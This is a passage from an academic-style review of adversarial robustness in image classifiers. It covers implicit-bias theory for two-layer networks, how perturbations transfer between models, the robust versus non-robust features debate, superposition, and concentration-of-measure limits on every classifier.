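The proof starts from what the KKT conditions say about a single hidden unit. Its weight vector has to be a combination of the training inputs:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ

with every λᵢ at least 0 and every sᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. A unit that adds to the score therefore has weights built from plus inputs with positive coefficients and minus inputs with negative ones, and a unit that subtracts from the score has the reverse. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the products between different examples are too small to cancel each example's product with itself. Subtracting z from a plus example hence lowers what every adding unit receives and raises what every subtracting unit receives.

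Some subtracting units may start below their thresholds, where a small increase in their input has no effect. The first part of the step brings all of them up to their thresholds, and the rest increases their total output until the score has dropped from 1 to −1 or below. The coefficients λᵢ differ between networks, but z doesn't depend on them, so the same vector works at any width and from any starting weights, provided that gradient flow classifies every training example correctly at some point.

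The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)), where c is the smaller class's share of the data. For the 3,333 examples, that expression is about 3.5. With the constant in the simplified bound at the end of the proof, z could be as long as 88, nearly the length of the inputs. The exact expressions earlier in the proof give a length of 8.7 for pushing the score to −1, and any length above 4.6 is enough to change the answer. Both are well below 25, the perturbation length that a robust network for the same data is sure to withstand.

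This shows that z succeeds, but a shorter change may succeed too. In the zero-bias network, moving a plus example along z brings its score to zero at a length of 3.46. The shortest change that does so has length 2.45 and points 45 degrees away from z. The two differ because z also subtracts all the other plus inputs, whose units already output nothing, and the shortest change does not. In this network, an attacker who knows only the data therefore finds a perturbation about 1.4 times as long as the smallest successful one.

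### Bigger datasets, and clusters

A limit of 3,333 examples for 10,000-number inputs is already strict, and for random inputs the limit falls to roughly √d. In experiments, the vector worked with far more examples than that. Vardi and colleagues trained on random inputs with 100 to 1,000 numbers each and up to d^1.5 examples, which is more than 31,000 for the largest inputs. After training, at least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the lowest one, and a single vector much shorter than √d flipped all of these. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly affected how long the vector had to be.

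They also prove a version for datasets of any size that sums only over the examples whose score is exactly 1, the lowest allowed. This weakens the case somewhat, because an attacker generally needs the trained network to identify those examples, so the vector can no longer be computed from the data by simple addition.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, avoid this problem by assuming that the data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, each with its own label. The training set can then be much larger than the input dimension. They prove that, with high probability over the training set, every limit of gradient flow classifies new inputs well, but the perturbation η Σ yⱼμⱼ, where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j, makes it misclassify nearly all of them. An attacker who knows the centres and their labels therefore doesn't need the training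 examples. Gradient flow converges to a fragile network even though a robust one, with one unit per cluster, exists for the same data. When the clusters are tight, nearest neighbour also withstands far larger changes than the trained network.

The cluster theorem starts to separate the two networks only at around 120,000 numbers per input, the size of a 200-by-200 colour photograph, or more if its hidden constant is large. With 10,000 numbers per input, orthogonal centres of length 100 and clusters of radius about 1, its conditions allow at most 26 clusters. The expression that governs the vector's length, √(d/(c²k)), is then about 39, more than the 12.5 that the robust network is supposed to withstand.

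### The same data with a different activation

The vectors in these theorems depend on the architecture as well as the data. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, used almost the same clustered data, rescaled so that the K cluster centres have length 1, and replaced ReLU with a polynomial version. Each unit's ReLU output is multiplied by a power of the cosine between the unit's weights and the input, so the output is much smaller for inputs at a wide angle to the weights.

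The choice of activation function affects what the units learn early in training, when their weights are still small and mainly changing direction. A ReLU unit turns towards an equally weighted sum of the examples that activate it, and it tends to end up pointing along the average of a whole class. A unit with the polynomial version of ReLU gives more weight to examples already close to its direction, so it tends to settle on a single cluster.

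Min and Vidal wrote down the two classifiers that training should produce and proved how large a perturbation each can withstand. The ReLU classifier's prediction can be changed by a perturbation of length about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, along the same signed sum of centres as before. For the polynomial classifier, the required length is about √2/2, regardless of K. With ten clusters, the lengths are 0.32 and 0.71. The direction also differs. The polynomial classifier's prediction changes halfway towards the centre of a single cluster with the opposite label, but a perturbation of length 0.71 along the signed sum of all ten centres doesn't change it.

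In 2024, it was still a conjecture that training produces these classifiers. Min and Vidal supported it by training networks of 2,000 units on ten clusters, and the results were close to the predictions. Polynomial units also made networks more resistant to a gradient-based attack when classifying real images of MNIST digits as odd or even, although the digits don't form orthogonal clusters. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reports that Min and Vidal have since proved the robustness of shallow polynomial networks trained by gradient flow on clustered data.

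An attacker who has the data but assumes the wrong activation function can therefore compute the wrong perturbation. This is consistent with the claim that data and training rule together fix the perturbation, because the activation function is part of the rule. So "the rule" can't just mean gradient descent in general.

### Finite training and deeper networks

Gradient flow reaches its limit only after infinite time, but real training stops after a finite number of steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues measured the resulting gap in a network with two hidden units and two training points, −1 with a negative label and +1 with a positive label. The best boundary is at 0, and both gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent converge to it. But after t steps of gradient descent, the boundary is still off by an amount proportional to 1/ln(t), and the starting weights determine the constant. Halving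 the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

Until training nears this limit, two runs with different seeds have boundaries in different places, so their smallest successful perturbations differ too. The universal vector may well still work in both runs, because a perturbation that overshoots the boundary can succeed even if the boundary moves a little. It worked in the experiments of Vardi and colleagues, but to get near the limit they raised the learning rate throughout training and continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which is longer than most engineers train.

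The larger gap is depth, because Vardi and colleagues left networks with more than two layers as an open question. Extending their result to deeper networks would require proving that training converges to KKT points and that all the KKT points of a deep network share a damaging vector. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the convergence proof to a broad set of deep networks, including many common ones in which scaling the weights doesn't simply scale the output, but it doesn't address robustness.

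The data and training rule may not determine the outcome of training without the seed. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies a simplified model of a deep classifier that treats the features entering the last layers as free variables. With a single layer on top, gradient flow moves toward one symmetric arrangement of the classes. With more layers, several arrangements are stable, and the flow may settle in any of them. The model has no inputs to perturb, so it can't show whether networks with different arrangements would also have different worst-case perturbations.

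### Robustness from the data alone

If data and training rule fix a network's weaknesses, it should be possible to change those weaknesses by editing only the data. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) tried this in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* using the kernel formula, which gives the trained predictor directly in terms of the training images. This let them adjust the images by gradient descent until the predictor resisted a gradient-based attack. They then trained ordinary networks on the edited images using standard training.

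They also tested an older dataset, which Ilyas and colleagues had made by using an already robust network to remove non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training images. Researchers had taken this dataset as evidence that standard training on the right data yields a robust model. The table gives accuracy on perturbed test images, first under a gradient-based attack of 20 or 40 steps and then under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of four attacks, not all of which use gradients.

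| Training images | Network | Gradient-based attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited MNIST | Small convolutional | 97% | 0% |
| Edited CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 67% | 0% |
| Edited CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 53% | 0.3% |
| Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 53% | 0% |
| Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 35% | 0.4% |

Neither approach withstood the stronger attacks at these budgets (0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10). Changing the training rule worked better. Adversarial training perturbs the training images against the current model at every step, and the small convolutional networks trained this way kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

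The networks trained on edited data became extremely confident. On images they classified correctly, the loss and its gradient shrank almost to zero, leaving the gradient too small to guide an attack. This is called gradient masking. Researchers had previously traced it to deliberate changes in a model, such as random or non-differentiable layers, but here the training images alone produced it. The editing procedure had used a gradient-based attack to measure robustness, and shrinking the gradients was enough to defeat that attack even though the damaging perturbations still existed.

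## How far separately trained models share the same weaknesses

If the training data alone determined the worst perturbation, two networks trained separately on the same data would have the same one. Most experiments test only whether a perturbation computed on one network also causes errors in the other. It often does, even when the networks have different architectures. The best-known explanation is that both networks learned the same fragile patterns from the data.

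### Patterns that predict the label but reverse easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an adversary changes each input, within the perturbation set, to minimize y·f(x). A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

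Suppose each input consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers, one coarse and one faint. For plus inputs, the coarse number averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the faint number averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. For minus inputs, the averages are −1 and −0.1. The sign of the faint number gives the right label 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the coarse number. Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and f(x) be either number after scaling. The average of y·f(x) is 0.89 for the faint number and 0.71 for the coarse one. An adversary who can move each number by 0.2 lowers these averages to −0.89 and 0.57. The faint number therefore predicts the label better on ordinary inputs, but its sign is usually wrong on attacked ones.

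The most accurate classifier for this problem weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. The typical plus input (1, 0.1) scores 1 + 4 = 5. The smallest successful perturbation has length 5/40, or about 0.125, and lies almost entirely along the faint number. Any training run that fits these two distributions accurately learns the same weights up to scale, so here the data determine the perturbation once the engineer chooses to maximise accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this kind of problem in general and show that adversarial training acts as if the inputs were noisier than they are, which reduces the weight on the faint number relative to the coarse one.

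### Removing the fragile patterns from CIFAR-10

To identify features in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and treated the activations in its second-to-last layer as its features. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its activations nearly matched those of x. They then gave the adjusted image the label of x. Because they chose the starting image without regard to that label, patterns that the network ignored should no longer predict the label.

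They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure using features from an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under ℓ2 attacks of two sizes.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
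| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced some robustness on one edited dataset and none on the other, so the difference must come from the data. The amount of robustness is less certain. Ilyas and colleagues ran attacks of up to 2,500 steps and tried a second attack with a different loss, and accuracy at the smaller budget, an ℓ2 length of 0.25, settled at about 48%. Both attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking may have inflated that figure. Networks trained on the same dataset later failed almost completely under AutoAttack, but that test allowed changes of 8/255 per pixel, which can reach an ℓ2 length of 1.7, about seven times the smaller budget. The two results therefore don't contradict each other.

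### Training images that look mislabelled

The robustified dataset concerns how easily a network breaks, while another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues bears more directly on which perturbations break it. They assigned each CIFAR-10 class the next class in the list as its new label, so the label for dogs was "frog". They then perturbed each dog image, within an ℓ2 length of 0.5, to make an ordinary network classify it as a frog, and stored the perturbed image with the label "frog". To a person, the resulting training set contains dogs labelled as frogs, frogs labelled as horses, and so on.

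A new network trained on this set classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly by their true labels, compared with 10% for guessing. Every training image had the wrong label for what a person could see in it, so what the network learned about real frogs came from the perturbations on the dogs. Its answers matched the shifted labels on only 16.2% of the test images. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the same procedure gave 64.4% accuracy on the true labels.

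Ilyas and colleagues also made a version with a random target class for each image, and test accuracy rose to 63.3% on CIFAR-10. This version is weaker evidence because the visible content of an image no longer predicts its label, and the perturbation can leak a little of a robust pattern, such as a slight green tint for frogs. Gabriel Goh showed that networks can learn from this leakage. In the shifted version, robust patterns consistently predict the wrong class, so leakage can't explain the result.

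When an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations for the shifted set, the outcome reversed. The fresh network's predictions matched the true labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time, so it had simply learned the shifted labels, such as "frog" for images of dogs.

If the perturbations had reflected only accidents in the first network's weights, they could not have taught another network to recognise real frogs. The shared-pattern explanation also predicts that perturbations should transfer more often to architectures that learn the shared patterns better. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted set. The better an architecture did on the real test set, the more often perturbations from the original network fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. This trend fits the prediction, although it rests on only five data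 points.

The same explanation can apply to universal perturbations, single changes that cause errors on many different inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues constructed them for image classifiers in 2017. A year later, Jetley, Lord and Torr found that some patterns meaningless to people both cause errors and contribute to a network's normal accuracy. Theory predicts a vector of this kind for two-layer networks after very long training. However, a universal perturbation has to work on many inputs, so it need not be the worst change for any of them.

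### Perturbations that damage only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that don't fit this account. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the target, then trained ten more copies from different random initializations. An ordinary targeted attack changes the image step by step to lower the target's loss on a chosen wrong class. Nakkiran's attack also lowers the ten copies' average loss on the correct class, to find a change that fools the target but not the copies. He then tested the perturbations on a new copy not used in the attack. The table shows how often each network gave the chosen wrong answer.

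| Budget | Attack | Target network | New copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| 8/255 per pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| ℓ2 length 2.5 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| ℓ2 length 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

A new network also learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's perturbations. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with the per-pixel budget, a network trained with the ordinary attack's perturbations reached 23.7% accuracy on the true labels, and one trained with his reached 2.5%. The latter network matched the shifted labels 75.9% of the time.

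These networks had the same data, architecture and optimiser and differed only in their random starts. For almost every image, one perturbation that fooled the target network also fooled a newly trained copy at least half the time, while another within the same budget hardly ever did. Requiring the perturbation to work on just one network lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. Whichever of the two perturbations raises the target's loss more is closer to the worst case, but the success rates don't show which one that is.

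Nakkiran's other example has no fragile pattern in the data. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of them have the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 such images was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel made it fail on almost every test image.

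This rules out the distribution as the source of the fragile directions, but not the training sample, because the network becomes fragile by memorising particular mislabelled training images. Nakkiran's test used only one network, so it doesn't show whether two networks that memorised the same 10,000 images would have similar weaknesses.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted both examples. They wrote that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples come only from useful features, or that the dataset alone produces them, since some architectures may be unable to learn some of the features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on the perturbed inputs don't learn to classify normal ones, which fits the view that perturbations transfer when they exploit patterns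 other networks have also learned. They still maintained that removing the accidental weaknesses wouldn't make a network robust.

That shows that both kinds of perturbation exist, but not which kind is usually closer to the input. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) trained four more copies of each attacked network, using the same procedure but different seeds, and used them to separate perturbations that manipulate features of the data from "adversarial bugs". The bugs often needed a smaller change to the input, but gradient-based attacks tended to find perturbations that manipulate features. If this holds generally, the smallest successful perturbation is often one that other copies don't share, and the usual attacks tend to miss it. Transfer tests that rely on those attacks would then overstate how similar the models' worst perturbations are.

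### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to how a network represents features internally. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once and the network can learn to ignore weak activations.

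An attacker can make the overlaps add up. Suppose the direction for "frog" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features. Raising one of those features by 0.2 adds only 0.01 to "frog", but raising all 100 adds 1, which may be as much as a real frog would add.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that represent 100 artificial features in 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network represents more features, and so has more superposition, when each feature is rarely present. Across 30 networks with different levels of sparsity, those with more superposition were generally damaged more by an ℓ2 attack limited to 10% of the average input length, although the damage dipped markedly where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a full-size ResNet18, nobody can yet set the amount of superposition or measure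 it directly, so Gorton and Lewis used a proxy, the error of an auxiliary network that tries to rewrite the activations as combinations of a few features. The error was lower for more robust networks, as their hypothesis predicts, but this is only indirect evidence that making a network more robust reduces superposition, and it doesn't test whether reducing superposition makes a network more robust.

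Their account also explains why another network can learn from the mislabelled training set. A perturbation towards "frog" works by activating many features that overlap with "frog", and these are real features that help to classify ordinary images.

Whether two networks share a weakness then depends on whether they arrange their features in the same way. In the small networks, all 100 features are equally common and equally important, so the data don't favour overlap between any particular pair, and the random initialisation must largely determine which features overlap. In real data, two features that rarely appear in the same image can overlap with little interference, so the data presumably favour some arrangements over others. Superposition is compatible with either position on what determines the perturbation, and Gorton and Lewis did not compare arrangements across seeds.

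### Transfer between different architectures

Nakkiran's copies had the same architecture, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared four architectures for ImageNet classification, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For each image, they mapped whether the loss rises, falls or barely changes as each colour value of each pixel increases. They then measured the cosine similarity between the maps for every pair of networks, averaged over 100 images.

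The similarity was near zero, as it would be for two unrelated maps, when at least one network in the pair was ordinary, and consistently positive when both were robust. This near-zero result is strong evidence that data alone do not determine the perturbation, at least for ordinary training. However, we can infer little from it about networks that differ only in their seed. Ross and colleagues found that small networks that differ only in their random initialization can have gradients with an overlap of 0.9 or more.

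Transfer rates followed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues used 500 images that every network classified correctly. They limited the change to each pixel to 4/255 because larger changes can degrade an image enough to cause errors even in networks that share no weakness. A standard gradient-based attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that network every time and the other three ordinary networks 2.8% of the time on average. The best of six attacks designed to transfer averaged 14.3%. It had reached 71.9% at the more usual limit of 16/255.

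Among robust networks, the standard attack transferred 5.8% of the time. Even a direct attack on these networks succeeded on only 14% to 42% of the images. Depending on the pair, a perturbation computed on another network was 10% to 32% as successful as one computed on the target itself, so it still failed on most of the images that a direct attack could break.

Perturbations transferred poorly even between models with the same architecture when their training methods differed. Those made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled its adversarially trained counterpart 0.4% of the time, although a direct attack on that counterpart succeeded 32.2% of the time. Perturbations made on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that perturbations made on adversarially trained models transfer significantly better than those made on ordinary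 ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that robust networks are sensitive to fewer and more meaningful parts of the image, and that other networks tend to be sensitive to those parts too.

The closest match came from systems that answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and swapped the image encoder. Perturbations made with one robust encoder, FARE, caused errors on 11.6% of the questions in a system that used another, SimCLIP. Attacking the SimCLIP system directly caused errors on 12.8%. Both encoders are fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model, CLIP, so their training was not independent.

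### Architecture, pretraining and data

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images to separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and training data. They combined six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one family of manipulations, and the fifth contained all of them. They attacked 2,000 manipulated images on every detector, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and tested the attacked images on all the other detectors, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors for each attack.

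One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other, CW–EOT, uses gradients to look for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and added noise. Each attack fooled the detector it was computed on more than 99% of the time. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW–EOT 19.5%.

To isolate each property's influence, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared it against pairs that didn't but matched in the other respects. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each property added to the transfer rate.

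| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

(The broad families are convolutional networks and transformers, and that row leaves out pairs with exactly the same architecture.)

Under AutoAttack, how far two models share weaknesses depends heavily on whether they share an architecture and hardly at all on whether they share training data. With CW–EOT, the training data matter more than the architecture, and pretraining, which also concerns data, matters most. A plausible reason is that CW–EOT perturbations have to survive rotation and noise, so they can't depend on fine detail in one architecture's response and must exploit a broader pattern, which is more likely to come from the data. Mamede and colleagues didn't measure gradients or representations,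 so this explanation remains a guess. The measured overlap between the same two models' weaknesses depends on the attack, because different attacks find different perturbations on the same network.

Low average rates can also hide a lot of overlap. For each target, Mamede and colleagues pooled the perturbations from every detector that had a different architecture and had not seen the target's whole training set. For 64.5% of the images, at least one perturbation in the pool fooled the target. This figure is an upper bound on an attacker's success rate, because the attacker would have to know which perturbation to use.

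The study trained each of its 60 configurations only once, so it can't show how much of the variation comes from the seed. In malware detection, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that adversarial examples made on a model with a different seed still transferred, and that combining several such models brought the success rate close to that of a direct attack.

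### Whether robust models converge

Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that adversarially robust models trained for the same task learn similar representations, whatever their architecture or random initialization. If so, the worst-case perturbation found on one robust model would be a good guide to the worst cases for the others. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the proposal on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using four measures of how similarly two networks represent the same images.

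On the full ImageNet collection, representations became more similar as robustness increased. On the other two datasets, most measures showed no reliable trend. Pairs of models gave the same answer on ordinary images less often as they became more robust.

Klabunde and colleagues then tried images that isolate what a given model responds to, made the way Ilyas and colleagues made their robustified training set. On these images, similarity did rise with robustness on all three datasets. Robust models thus seem to use more of the same input patterns but still give different answers. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the answers more similar. That layer matters as much as the rest for a worst-case perturbation, because the loss depends on the final answer. So two models can be sensitive to the same parts of an image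 and still differ in which change to those parts does the most damage.

### A shared weakness and a shared worst case

A perturbation that transfers to another model need not be the worst one for that model. For linear models with weights (3, −1, 2) and (1, 1, 4), the first model's worst perturbation raises the second model's loss from 0.40 to only 0.74, while the second model's own worst perturbation raises it to 0.97. A transfer test would count both perturbations as successes.

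Failed transfer is also inconclusive, because a network can have many perturbations that are almost equally bad. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest point at which a network's answer changes. They then looked for the nearest such point in a direction perpendicular to the first, then in one perpendicular to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a change of ℓ2 length 0.25 in the nearest direction was enough to change the network's answer for 98% of the images, and the same length in the fourth direction was enough for 93%. Directions between the ones they found mostly worked at similar distances too.

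Because so many perturbations are nearly tied, a slight difference between two networks can change which one is worst. The two networks' worst perturbations could then be perpendicular even though each network is almost as vulnerable to the other's as to its own. Paiton and colleagues found that the curvature of the boundary was consistent across seeds, but curvature does not specify where the boundary's nearest point lies.

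A better test would compare damage instead of direction. Take two models A and B that differ only in their seed, and let δ_A and δ_B be their worst-case perturbations for the same input x. Write L_B for model B's loss on the correct label. The ratio

r = [L_B(x + δ_A) − L_B(x)] / [L_B(x + δ_B) − L_B(x)]

is 1 if A's worst perturbation is also a worst one for B, and close to 0 if it barely affects B. For the two linear models, it is about 0.6. Because r measures loss, near-ties don't distort it. If B has several perturbations that are almost equally bad and A's worst is one of them, r is close to 1 whatever the angle between δ_A and δ_B.

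None of the transfer studies measured this ratio. Measuring it would require training perhaps twenty copies of a network with different seeds, finding each copy's worst perturbation of the same few hundred inputs, and calculating r for every pair. The networks would have to be small enough for an exact solver, or for a search that provably comes close to the worst case. Using only a gradient-based attack would probably bias the result towards agreement, if such attacks favour the perturbations that copies share. Repeating the comparison with different architectures, and then with fresh training samples from the same source, would separate the effect of the data from that of the training rule.

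If r stayed near 1 across architectures, the data would almost determine the worst perturbation by themselves. If r were near 1 between seeds but much lower between architectures, the worst perturbation would depend on both the data and the training rule. If r were low even between seeds, knowing the data and the training rule would not be enough to work out the worst perturbation without the trained weights.

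## Limits the data distribution sets on every classifier

A distribution of inputs can limit the robustness of every classifier, including classifiers that fail in different ways. Proofs of such limits don't depend on the classifier's architecture, training rule or weights. Most rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. In a distribution with this property, any region that contains a non-negligible share of the inputs is close to nearly all the others. If the inputs a classifier gets wrong make up such a region, nearly every input is close to an error.

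### Gaussian inputs

Suppose an input consists of d independent numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Φ(t) be the probability that one such number is below t. If a region has probability Φ(a), then by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the points within a distance r of it have probability at least Φ(a + r).

Now take a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs. Since Φ(−2.33) is 0.01, at least Φ(0), or half, of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. A typical input with 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, has length √3072, or about 55. A change of about 4% of that length is therefore enough for half of the inputs. (An error here is a point where the answer is wrong for that point itself, so a change that also alters the correct label doesn't count.)

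The inequality becomes an equality when the errors fill a half-space, for example all inputs whose first number is above 2.33. An input whose first number x₁ is below 2.33 is 2.33 − x₁ away from an error. If the errors form any other shape with the same probability, the share of inputs within any given distance of an error is at least as large. This calculation does not depend on the dimension d, but inputs get longer as d grows, so a change of the same size becomes smaller relative to the input.

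A random step of length 2.33 changes x₁ by only about 0.04, so this classifier almost always withstands random noise of that size. Reducing the error rate improves worst-case robustness slowly. The error rate has to fall from 1% to about two in a million to double the distance within which half of the inputs have an error, from 2.33 to 4.65.

A second classifier might err wherever the second number is above 2.33. It would have the same error rate and the same distances to errors, but its smallest successful perturbations would be perpendicular to the first classifier's.

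### What the theorems assume

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied artificial data for which the correct answer is known everywhere. Each input lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which. They proved that if a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most of the order of

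Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where n is the dimension. In 500 dimensions, that is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%.

In "Adversarial Spheres", a network trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million test points. A gradient-based attack confined to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. For any classifier that gets one in ten million points on the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.23.

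This theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Such a classifier exists here because a sphere of radius 1.15 separates the classes perfectly. Gilmer and colleagues found that a network whose hidden units square their inputs learned a perfect boundary when it received new points throughout training. When trained on only a million points, the same network made no errors in testing but still had adversarial examples.

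Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, carried the Gaussian inequality over to images. They assumed that a smooth function, such as an image-generating network, turns Gaussian vectors into images. In the simplest version, moving the vector by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. If no class makes up more than half of the images, a change of length η is enough to alter any classifier's answer on at least a share

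1 − √(π/2) e^(−(η/L)²/2)

of them. For η = 2L, the share is 83%. Since this counts every change of answer, it applies to perfect classifiers too, and to people.

They proved a similar result for transfer. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of the images and no class is too common, then for at least 73% of the images a single perturbation no longer than 2L changes both classifiers' answers. The distribution therefore guarantees that the classifiers share a perturbation on those images, but it need not be the worst one for either classifier.

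The limit depends on L, which Fawzi and colleagues estimated from generators trained on real photographs. They calculated that a change of 10% of the typical image length must be enough to alter any classifier's answer for a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. For an adversarially trained network, 0.2% was enough, so the limit was about 50 times the robustness that network achieved.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, didn't assume a generator. Their images are points in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1, and the density of a class never exceeds U times the density of uniform noise. If a classifier assigns the class to at most half of the cube, then a random image of that class is either misclassified already or has a successful perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, with probability at least

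1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

(The exponent follows a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.)

For uniform noise, U is 1, and a perturbation of length 2 almost certainly exists. But if a class is spread evenly over a slightly smaller cube, with sides of 0.995 instead of 1, U is nearly 5 million in 3,072 dimensions, and the bound for length 2 falls below zero. The bound for length 10 falls below zero when the sides are 0.9. The bound is also weak for ℓ∞ limits, which most image research uses.

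Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, removed the assumptions about the data by counting all possible images equally. They proved that if a class covers at most half of all possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, fewer than 1% of the images in it keep their label under every change to 633 of their 150,528 colour values. The theorem also applies to human labelling, and Dai and Gifford point out that a line drawing can add meaning to an image by changing few pixels. However, nearly all possible images look like static, so the theorem does not rule out a classifier that is robust on every photograph anyone will ever take.

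### Whether real images are concentrated enough

As a quick check on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues cut off a half-space containing 1% of the images, along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from an image to this region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would allow a similar number of errors to be much further away.

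In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of check into a general method. For a region E, let E_ε contain every point within ε of E. The concentration function h(α, ε) is the smallest probability E_ε can have when E has probability at least α. No classifier with an ordinary error rate of α can have a robust error below h(α, ε). They use the term "intrinsic robustness" for the best robust accuracy that any such classifier could reach.

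Computing h exactly would require searching every possible region with full knowledge of the distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues had only samples, which a search over very flexible regions would overfit. For ℓ∞ limits, they therefore considered only regions made up of everything outside a set number of boxes. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together at suitable rates.

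Their program finds the most densely packed training images, groups them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. The error region is everything outside the boxes. For ℓ2 limits, it builds the error region from balls instead. The table compares the results on test images with the best models they found in the literature, at similar ordinary error rates.

| Data and budget | Model's ordinary error | Model's robust error under attack | Robust error of the region found |
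|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.2% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
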